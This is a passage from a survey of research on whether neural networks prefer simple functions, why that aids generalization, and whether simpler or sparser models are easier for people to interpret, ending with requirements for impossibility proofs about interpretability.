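Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They agree that anyone can present any prior as a preference for simplicity by giving the shortest codewords to whatever the prior favors. They therefore measure a program's length relative to what the learner can already fetch, and speak of accessibility instead of simplicity. For example, someone with internet access can retrieve the text of *Hamlet* with a short command instead of writing it all out. The choice of base language matters less on this account, because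 a program can also fetch interpreters for other languages.

One of their examples concerns an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits, and so does

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

if we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder. The two disagree about x = 0, where the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. We could easily write a learner that picks the first function after one example. A learner that picks the second after one example would need the numbers 8 and 11 built into it, and we don't have them yet.

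Ebtekar and colleagues argue from this that a theory of generalization needs universal induction, meaning a mixture like Solomonoff's. Classical theorems leave the user to choose a hypothesis class or preferences among hypotheses. An engineer may know enough about a specialized task to choose well, but people now give general-purpose AI systems almost every kind of task, so nobody can make that choice for each one. Past success can't justify the choice either, according to their no-free-lunch argument about series of problems.

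They start from their result that a predictor can beat this mixture only with extra information about the data. No small program can create such information, so no predictor we could build will do much better. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. As they acknowledge, it also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since every predictor we could build might be bad.

The comparison allows the mixture unlimited computing time, so it doesn't establish how well real systems should perform. Ebtekar and colleagues cite some evidence that current AI systems behave a little like the ideal mixture. In one study, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictions. But such evidence only shows what particular systems do, so it doesn't answer Sterkenburg's objection that approximations lose the guarantee.

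### Are real data sets compressible?

If real datasets were drawn at random from all possible datasets, each equally likely, almost none would be compressible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* with bzip2, a standard compression program. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, then shuffled the data and compressed them again. The compressed sizes include the program needed to decompress the files.

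| Data set | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Shuffling changes only the order of the symbols, so the difference in compressed size between the original and shuffled data measures structure in the order. The text takes less than half as much space in its original order as it does shuffled, but for the audio the difference is only about 14%. If all data sets of the same size were equally likely, the probability of one compressing as far as the text did would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987).

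That probability is decisive evidence against equal weights, but any regularity would be. Predicting labels also requires the rule that connects inputs to labels to be compressible. Goldblum and colleagues measured this with a two-part code, which describes a trained network and then uses it to encode the labels.

Writing out 10,000 yes/no labels takes 10,000 bits. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 every time, the labels take only 1,520 bits. If the network itself compresses to 3,000 bits, the total is 4,520, less than half the original. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings for most of the tables they tested and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two well-known labeled image collections.

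The same calculation explains why no small network can learn patternless labels. A small network that predicted them much better than chance would compress them, which is impossible for patternless labels. But the existence of a short description doesn't guarantee that a given learner will succeed, because the learner may never find it.

Goldblum and colleagues also took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned the columns into the pixels of an image, and trained a network designed for photographs on the result. The network predicted well, even though neighboring columns in a table need not be related the way neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to be.

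To explain this, they used a version of the Occam bound that gives each hypothesis its own weight. With a weight of 2^(−K) for a network that compresses to K bits, the bound is

risk ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n).

With 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits after training on 60,000 examples has an expected error on new data at most 7.6 percentage points above its training error. For the networks trained on tables, the bounds accounted for most of the measured performance. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that very different data sets share a kind of structure that one general bias can exploit.

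The evidence comes from data that people chose to collect and label, usually because they expected to find a pattern. That makes it weaker evidence about the world in general, but this matters less to someone whose problem resembles the ones tested. Ebtekar and colleagues also object that using this evidence is another way of arguing from past success.

### Do language models prefer simple sequences?

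A bias toward simplicity helps only if learners have one. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences produced by short formulas. The formulas combined the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... The researchers measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest encoded formula that produces it.

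The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence of 30 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than the smallest version did.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. They had the models generate ten-digit binary sequences and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that repeats to form it. A sequence of ten 0s has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences have complexity 1, so ten flips of a fair coin would produce one of them about 0.2% of the time. The untrained models produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex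 ones, and trained models showed an even stronger preference.

They also generated 100,000 sequences of length 100 from each source. Sequences from both trained and untrained networks were simpler, on average, than random ones. An untrained network can therefore guess the next symbol of a simple sequence better than chance, although its average accuracy over all possible sequences is exactly 50%.

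The results show that language models prefer some kinds of short programs and that this preference doesn't come entirely from training. It may not extend to every kind of short program, because these measures of complexity favor repetition and arithmetic.

### Varying a network's bias

A network with a simplicity bias may predict well for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the bias and measured the effect on prediction in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025).

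Mingard and colleagues used networks with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, which allow 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. To measure a network's bias before training, they drew its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated a function's complexity by listing its 128 outputs in order and applying a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind many file compressors.

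The spread of the random weights controlled the strength of the bias toward simple functions. With a spread of 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its estimated complexity. With a spread of 8, the bias was weaker, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as an average function.

Each complex function is less probable than a simple one, but there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about 2^20 times as many with complexity 60 as with complexity 40. If each complex function is 2^20 times less probable, the two groups have the same total probability. If each is only 2^10 times less probable, the complex group is still about a thousand times as likely to come up. With a spread of 1, the networks produced functions of all complexities about equally often, while with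 a spread of 8 they mostly produced complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks until they fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set.

- When the true function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. The functions they learned were usually simpler than the true one, while the weakly biased networks usually learned functions that were more complex.
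- When the true function was very complex, both kinds of network predicted poorly.
- A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit did no better than chance.

In another test, with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. The random learner's error grew steadily as they raised the limit above the complexity of the true function, as the Occam bound suggests. The error of the strongly biased networks hardly changed, because they almost never learned the more complex functions even when these were allowed.

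A rival explanation is that changing the spread of the weights also affects how training proceeds. To address this, Mingard and colleagues used random networks to predict the results of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the data. The products matched the main trends in the results of training. This suggests that, in these small networks, training mostly preserves a bias already present in the random weights.

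The bias may come from redundancy. A wide network has spare units, so it can compute the same function as a narrow one in many ways. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions which narrower networks can compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weights. Random weights are therefore more likely to compute such a function. It is unknown whether this extends to all short programs.

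Mingard and colleagues see a similarity between the networks' prior and Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting but doubts that the comparison adds anything. The networks' prior resembles the one associated with a popular compression method, and he thinks the useful next step is to find out which kinds of data suit it.

### Why a perfect fit can still predict well

In the seven-input experiments, the networks fit their training data perfectly, and some still predicted well. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses the same phenomenon in large networks. Interpolation is a perfect fit to the training data, and it is benign if the network also predicts new data well.

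In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a standard data set and reached low error on both training and test images. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the networks again. The networks fit the random labels almost perfectly, but their test error was necessarily high because the labels had no relation to the images.

The networks fit random labels, so the class of functions they can reach in practice is not small. They still did very well on the real labels when Zhang's team switched off three common techniques that discourage overfitting. So neither a small class nor an explicit penalty explains their success.

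Classical bounds can't explain it either when labels are noisy. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random. No hypothesis can then have a risk below 10%, but a network that fits every training label has a training error of zero. The gap between risk and training error is at least 10 percentage points no matter how much data there is, so no theorem can guarantee a smaller one.

A perfect fit to the six measurements near the line y = x can be harmless. We can add a narrow spike to the best straight line at each measurement, so that the curve passes through the measurement. If each spike is 0.001 wide, the spikes cover only about 0.1% of the range from 0 to 5. The new curve has zero training error, like the polynomial of degree five, but makes nearly the same predictions as the line.

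Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin mathematically analyzed both linear regression with very many inputs and simplified two-layer networks. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe their result, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise.

The learner must still choose the spiked line over the many other curves that fit. In linear models, gradient descent makes a similar choice automatically. Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ for an example whose correct value is 2. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally and stops at (1, 1). The pairs (2, 0) and (5, −3) also fit, but (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares. The smallest weights that fit often give a smooth function. Researchers have proved this behavior of gradient descent for linear models and use those models as a guide to deep networks, where the theory is less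 complete.

This also helps explain double descent. As Belkin and colleagues enlarged the class of functions in their 2019 experiments, test error fell and then rose, as the classical theory predicts. It peaked around the point where the class was just large enough to fit the training data, and then fell again. With six coefficients and six points, only one polynomial fits, and it may predict new points badly. A larger class contains many functions that fit, and the smoothest of them never gets less smooth as the class grows. Curth and colleagues argue that, for several methods other than deep learning, the second fall disappears if we measure the size of the class properly.

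### Is this Occam's razor?

All of these explanations assume that when two functions fit the data perfectly, the smoother or simpler one will predict better. If the true relationship zigzags between the measured points, the spiked line will be wrong almost everywhere. Many researchers call this assumption Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the name makes it look better supported than it is.

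Sterkenburg's defense of simple classes rested on a theorem and did not assume that the world is simple. The newer explanations concern properties of individual functions, namely small weights, smoothness or short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects any of these properties to good prediction. Calling these properties "simplicity" makes an assumption about the world sound like a familiar rule of method.

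Goldblum's bound looks like a counterexample, since it applies to an individual network and gives useful numbers. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible. A network that fits random labels would not compress, so the bound would be useless. The theorem is valid for any data, but its usefulness depends on structure in the data that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

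Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to defend the assumption. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes that we accept a preference for simple laws as a basic principle of reasoning about the physical world. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the related claim that the world is simple hard to believe when stated so generally. The success of machine learning may be evidence for that claim, but using the claim to explain that success would then be circular.

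People may also make the data simple when they decide what to record and how to classify it. This could apply to a carefully labeled image collection, but less to text that companies gather from the internet with little selection.

A more modest defense is to identify the structure in each field separately. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities, including patterns that recur predictably across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This gives a specific, testable reason to trust networks with images. But it doesn't support a general rule in favor of simplicity, and Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that "simple" is the right word for such structure.

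Their argument doesn't show that the assumption is false. The compression measurements are evidence that it holds for many data sets, and Mingard's experiments show that networks with a stronger bias toward simplicity do better when it holds. But both are empirical findings about particular problems, so the case for simplicity in deep learning extends only to the range of problems tested.

### When a bias toward simplicity hurts

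A strict limit on complexity does harm when it excludes the true function. In Mingard's experiments with such a limit, networks usually could not fit even their training data if the limit was below the true function's complexity. The ideal limit was exactly that complexity, which a learner wouldn't know in advance.

Goldblum and colleagues give a larger example. GoogLeNet, a relatively small image network, does well on the CIFAR collections but poorly on the much larger ImageNet. ViT-B/16, a bigger and more flexible network, has the opposite strengths. They averaged the outputs of the two networks and added a penalty for relying on ViT-B/16, and the combination did well on both small and large data sets. They got similar results with a high-degree polynomial by penalizing its higher powers more heavily. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and as well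 as an ordinary high-degree one when data were plentiful.

A mild preference for simplicity can also be wrong for some tasks. Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the simplicity bias of standard networks comes from ReLU, the function that most of their units apply to their inputs. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's team found networks with ReLU units nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. Goldblum's image network did predict well from tables, but this showed only that its bias was good enough to beat guessing by a wide margin, and a different bias could have done better.

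Ohad Shamir reached a related conclusion by mathematical analysis in 2022. In the settings he studied, if a method's perfect fit is harmless on one learning problem, it is harmful on some others.

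## Is a simple model also an interpretable one?

Preferring simpler models can improve prediction without producing a model that people understand. A short description may take too long to work through, or may rely on concepts the reader doesn't have. Experiments have found that a smaller, more visible model can make one task easier for people and another harder.

### Short descriptions that explain little

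Suppose engineers train a neural network with a million 32-bit weights on examples generated by a short program. Writing out the weights takes 32 million bits. But anyone can recreate them exactly by running the training code on the same data with the same random seed, the number that determines every random choice during training. If the training code, the program that generates the data and the seed fit into 10 kilobytes, they describe the network in about 80,000 bits, 1/400 of the length of the list of weights.

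This recipe is complete and correct, but it doesn't explain how the network works. A reader learns where the weights came from, but not which parts of an input matter or how they lead to an output. For a large language model, the training text usually takes up more space than the weights, so the recipe is short only for someone who already has the text.

A short program can also describe perfect chess. It lists every way the game could continue, marks each finished game as a win, loss or draw, and works backward, choosing at each position the move with the best result for the player whose turn it is. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an online essay, points out that almost anyone could understand this program. No computer could finish running it, because there are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, and the number grows exponentially.

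If a computer could finish the search, it might find that a certain move wins. To see why, a player would need an answer to every reply, then an answer to every reply after that, and so on. If the win takes 20 more moves and the opponent has 30 possible replies each time, the player would have to check 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29, lines of play. Nobody could follow the reason the move wins, even though the rule that chose it is easy to understand.

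Both examples combine a short description with a long computation. Whether people know the concepts involved is a separate matter. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) gives the example of a language model that decides whether a post is about politics. The model may have hundreds of billions of parameters, but most people can guess its answers because they know what politics is.

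| | Description | Computation | Familiar concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network given as a training recipe | Short | Long, because training comes first | Often not |
| Exhaustive chess search | Short | Impossibly long | Winning is familiar, but the reason for a move may not be |
| Language model that picks out political posts | Very long | Long | Yes |
| Count of words from an unfamiliar list | Short | Short | No |

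### Do people understand smaller models better?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some participants had a version with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. Some could see the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. For ordinary apartments, both versions gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

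In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula and its coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-input model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating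 ordinary prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the coefficients again corrected the model's prediction less. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference among those who did get it. The researchers also found no disadvantage to seeing the coefficients in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. Visible coefficients therefore seem to do harm when they draw attention away from the case at hand. They did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would overprice.

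The participants in that study were laypeople working with one formula. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity. People read short sets of rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra concept, a combination of conditions that people had to work out along the way, added about six.

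A common way to shorten a set of rules is to name a recurring condition and then use the name. In this experiment, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such conditions instead of naming them. None of the variations significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. The researchers kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly by excluding people who failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use such rules.

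Popowski and colleagues tested whether familiar concepts matter more than a simple mechanism. They assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each person saw a feed in ranked order, without any description of the algorithm, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. The researchers expected success only if an algorithm met three conditions:

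- Its concept comes easily to mind.
- Its behavior fits together as one concept.
- It applies the concept as the person would.

Predictions were most accurate for algorithms that met all three conditions, including some based on language models. They were close to random when any condition failed, even for algorithms as simple as counting certain words. The third condition comes close to assuming the result, since a person who applies the right concept the same way the algorithm does will predict it well. But the experiment shows that a short program can be harder to predict from its behavior than a huge one.

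A person can predict a model's decisions well without knowing how the model works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)* describes an experiment with a simulated AI that classified graphs by the peaks and troughs in one region. Some participants predicted its decisions accurately but described its rule wrongly. They may, for instance, have learned to associate a highlighted shape with an answer without knowing what the AI was measuring.

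A simplified model can also be accurate but disagree with the model it replaces. If two classifiers are each right in 90% of cases but make their mistakes on different cases, they disagree 20% of the time. *How Simple Can It Get? (2026)* reduced equations for financial decisions to scorecards and simple tallies, and found that a simpler rule could classify well without reproducing the original model's decisions. The 36 people who compared the versions found the simplified ones easier, but this measured preference, and nobody used the rules to make real decisions.

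### What does interpretability cost in accuracy?

Many researchers assume that interpretable models are less accurate, while others report no loss or even a gain. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both can be right. They leave interpretability undefined and suppose only that someone can decide, without looking at the training data, which hypotheses in a class count as interpretable. Requiring interpretability then means minimizing training error over only the interpretable hypotheses.

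As with any smaller class, the lowest achievable risk (the approximation error) stays the same or rises, while the learner's excess risk above that minimum (the estimation error) often falls. In the following example, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples.

| | Lowest risk in class | Total risk, 500 examples | Total risk, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
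| All hypotheses | 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 | 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09 |
| Interpretable hypotheses | 0.11 | 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14 | 0.11 + 0.003 = 0.113 |

Restricting the choice to interpretable models improves accuracy with 500 examples and reduces it with 50,000. If this smaller class contained a hypothesis as good as the best in the larger one, the restriction would not reduce accuracy at either sample size.

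Even when data are scarce, a larger class can have a lower estimation error than a smaller one. If the larger class contains an almost perfect hypothesis, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples, rather than 1/√m. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the larger class has a capacity (a measure of flexibility such as VC dimension) of 100, and the smaller, interpretable class has a capacity of 25. Leaving out constants, the larger class has an estimation error of about 100/10,000 = 0.01. If the interpretable class contains no almost perfect hypothesis, its estimation error is about √(25/10,000) = 0.05.

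Interpretability can also make learning harder for a computer. Suppose a bank approves a loan if boxes 1 and 2 are ticked, or boxes 3 and 4 are ticked, or box 5 is ticked. We can write the same rule as a list of requirements, all of which an approved form must meet:

- at least one of boxes 1, 3 and 5
- at least one of boxes 1, 4 and 5
- at least one of boxes 2, 3 and 5
- at least one of boxes 2, 4 and 5

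A learner can find such a list by starting with every possible requirement of this kind and deleting those that some approved form violates. A ten-box form has at most 20^3 = 8,000 possible requirements, because each of the three conditions can require any one of the ten boxes to be either ticked or empty. But under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can always find a rule with three alternatives, like the bank's original one, as the number of boxes grows.

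The long list needs more examples and is probably harder to read, but it represents the same function. Interpretability can therefore depend on a function's written form. A learner that must produce the readable version may be unable to find it, even when that version would be perfectly accurate.

### Sets of equally good models

In 2019, Lesia Semenova and Cynthia Rudin proposed a way to identify problems that have a simple and accurate model. They consider the Rashomon set, which contains all the hypotheses that fit the data almost as well as the best one. It is named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set makes up a large share of the hypothesis class, it is likely to include a simple model.

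Suppose 1% of the hypotheses in a class are nearly as good as the best, and 500 hypotheses are simple. If the simple ones are scattered through the class as if at random, the probability that none of them is near-best is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A learner restricted to simple hypotheses would then almost certainly have a near-best one to choose from.

The argument depends heavily on the size of that share. In the class of all functions on the ten-box form, fewer than one function in 2^700 agrees with a given rule on at least 95% of the 1,024 forms, so even 2^100 simple functions would almost certainly not include one by chance. Simple hypotheses also aren't a random sample of the class, so they may be much more or much less likely to be good than the others. A large Rashomon set is a reason to look for a good simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

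Dziugaite and colleagues treat this as a case of their model in which the restriction raises the lowest available risk by less than it reduces estimation error. When the Rashomon set is small, the restriction may raise that risk substantially.

### Language models with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models more interpretable by restricting their connections. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

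They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behavior. They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while still reaching a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They removed a unit by fixing its activity at its average value. The remaining circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well overall.

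The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, a later part of the network uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than the small size of a circuit. But the researchers studied only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day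 on each.

Making a network of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, even though the larger network has a longer description. Its description is longer because it must specify where each nonzero weight is, and having ten times as many possible positions adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight.

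Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found something similar when they restricted neuron activity instead of weights. In each layer of their small story-writing model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons could be active at once. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then predict from that description alone whether the neuron would respond to new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one.

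In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for the contexts in which this changed the network's predictions. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

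The circuits themselves may be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the smaller circuits on three English-language tasks, but also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although the full model had no reason to have learned the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

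In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could then succeed by finding the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. Many of the circuits, though small and readable, didn't work the way the model did. They failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

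Drori blames the method for extracting circuits, not the sparse training. A difference in procedure may also contribute to the problem, since Drori set removed units to zero instead of to their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful ones.

Gao and colleagues also report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce interpretable models at the frontier. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey from November 2026, still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Gao's team has begun training sparse models to match the internal activity of existing dense ones. In two examples, changing a unit in the sparse model led to a corresponding change in the dense model that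 shifted its output in the expected direction.

Special training may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activity into features.

### Judging explanations by their virtues

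If circuit size is not enough to identify a good explanation, researchers need other standards. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes its standards from the philosophy of science. It first requires that an explanation make testable predictions, refer to real parts of the model and trace the steps from cause to effect. The training recipe fails this test, however short it is, because it doesn't trace how the trained network turns an input into an output.

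They then compare valid explanations by their virtues, the properties they regard as signs of truth. One virtue is fruitfulness, or success in predicting data not used to construct the explanation. Another is co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than separately. Suppose an explanation implies that a model will either approve all of ten applications or refuse them all, with equal probability. Each decision on its own has a probability of ½, so encoding the ten decisions separately takes 10 bits. The ten identical decisions together also have a probability of ½, so encoding them together takes 1 bit, and the co-explanation is 9 bits.

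Simplicity is a virtue in an explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of it: the number of things the explanation mentions, its description length given what the reader already knows, and its Kolmogorov complexity. The first two can rank sparse autoencoders differently. Suppose one autoencoder describes a model's activity with 20 features from a list of 1,000, and another uses 15 features from a list of a million. The second uses fewer features, but identifying each one takes about 20 bits instead of 10, so the whole description takes about 300 bits instead of 200.

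Ayonrinde and colleagues had earlier proposed judging sparse autoencoders by description length for a similar reason. Counting active features favors longer lists of more specific features, while description length penalizes longer lists. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, using description length gives researchers a principled way to choose how many features to include.

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, which means that no small edit should increase

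log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

If logarithms are base 2 and complexity is measured in bits, this is the two-part code from minimum description length with its sign reversed. For example, an exception that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. The rule discourages researchers from rescuing a bad explanation with a series of exceptions. But treating simplicity as a sign of truth faces the same objections here as Occam's razor faces elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave open which measure of simplicity suits interpretability.

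The method they rate most highly, compact proofs, measures an explanation's simplicity by the computation it requires instead of the length of its text. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high bound with little computation.

Suppose a loan form has ten boxes, and a model approves the loan if the weights of the ticked boxes add up to more than 9.5. Box 1 has a weight of 10, and the other nine have weights between 0 and 1. We could prove that only box 1 matters by running the model on all 1,024 possible forms, but it is quicker to check that box 1's weight exceeds 9.5 and that the other nine weights together do not. The explanation "box 1 decides" makes this shorter proof possible.

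The exhaustive chess program would score badly by this standard because its short text saves no computation. However, researchers don't yet know how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

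## What must a proof of a limit on interpretability establish?

Nobody has fully explained a large neural network, but that doesn't prove it's impossible. Proving that would take a limit theorem, which shows that no explanation of a stated kind can exist, be found or be singled out. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed about 40 claimed limits that matter to AI researchers. They marked "unexplainability" as unproven, and found that some of the other theorems were too specific or had hidden assumptions that limited their use.

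A convincing proof about interpretability would need seven things:

1. a measure of interpretability, or of something interpretability requires
2. a claim about every possible explanation, not just those that one method produces
3. a claim about models that training produces, not random or worst-case functions
4. a stated fidelity over stated inputs
5. the question that the explanation has to answer
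6. a link between the formal measure and what a reader can grasp
7. numbers large enough to matter

### A measure of interpretability

According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the argument for unexplainability equates an explanation with a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that a computer can check leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. If every explanation were a proof, those truths would have no explanation within the system. But a bank can explain why it refused an applicant by pointing out that the applicant's income was below $20,000, which isn't a proof in a formal system. Without a measure of interpretability, we can't turn a limit on proofs into a limit on explanations.

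The measure only has to capture a property that every interpretable explanation must have, not everything that makes an explanation good. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) uses length, because an explanation that is too long to read can't be interpretable. A short explanation can still be useless, as the exhaustive chess program shows, but the argument only requires shortness to be necessary. If a proof instead ruled out explanations with a merely helpful property, such as taking the form of a small decision tree, there could still be a good explanation of another kind.

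### Every explanation, and the right models

Suppose a bank approves a loan if exactly one of boxes 1 and 2 is ticked. One way to explain the decisions is to score each box by how much ticking it raises the approval rate. If all forms are equally common, both boxes score zero, because half of the forms are approved whether or not a given box is ticked. Someone could prove that no set of such scores reveals the rule, even though one sentence explains it completely. Suzuki and Wang likewise criticize earlier impossibility theorems for covering only particular methods, such as scoring inputs or building decision trees.

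A counting argument doesn't meet the third requirement. It shows that almost no function has a short, exact explanation, because very few functions have short descriptions. But like the no-free-lunch theorems, a result about nearly all functions may not apply to the few that training produces, and the experiments of Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks strongly favor simple functions.

A proposed formal test of interpretability has a similar gap. The Alignment Research Center, a research organization, set it out in *a computational no coincidence principle*, which tries to make precise the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that apparently outrageous coincidences happen for a reason. The test uses random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can be undone. (These are circuits in the sense of computer hardware, not parts of a trained network.)

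Suppose the strings have 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so with probability 1/1,024, so we expect about 1,024 of those inputs to give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none does is about 10^(−445). The conjecture is that for every circuit with this property, a fast checker will accept some explanation, while for 99% of random circuits it will accept none.

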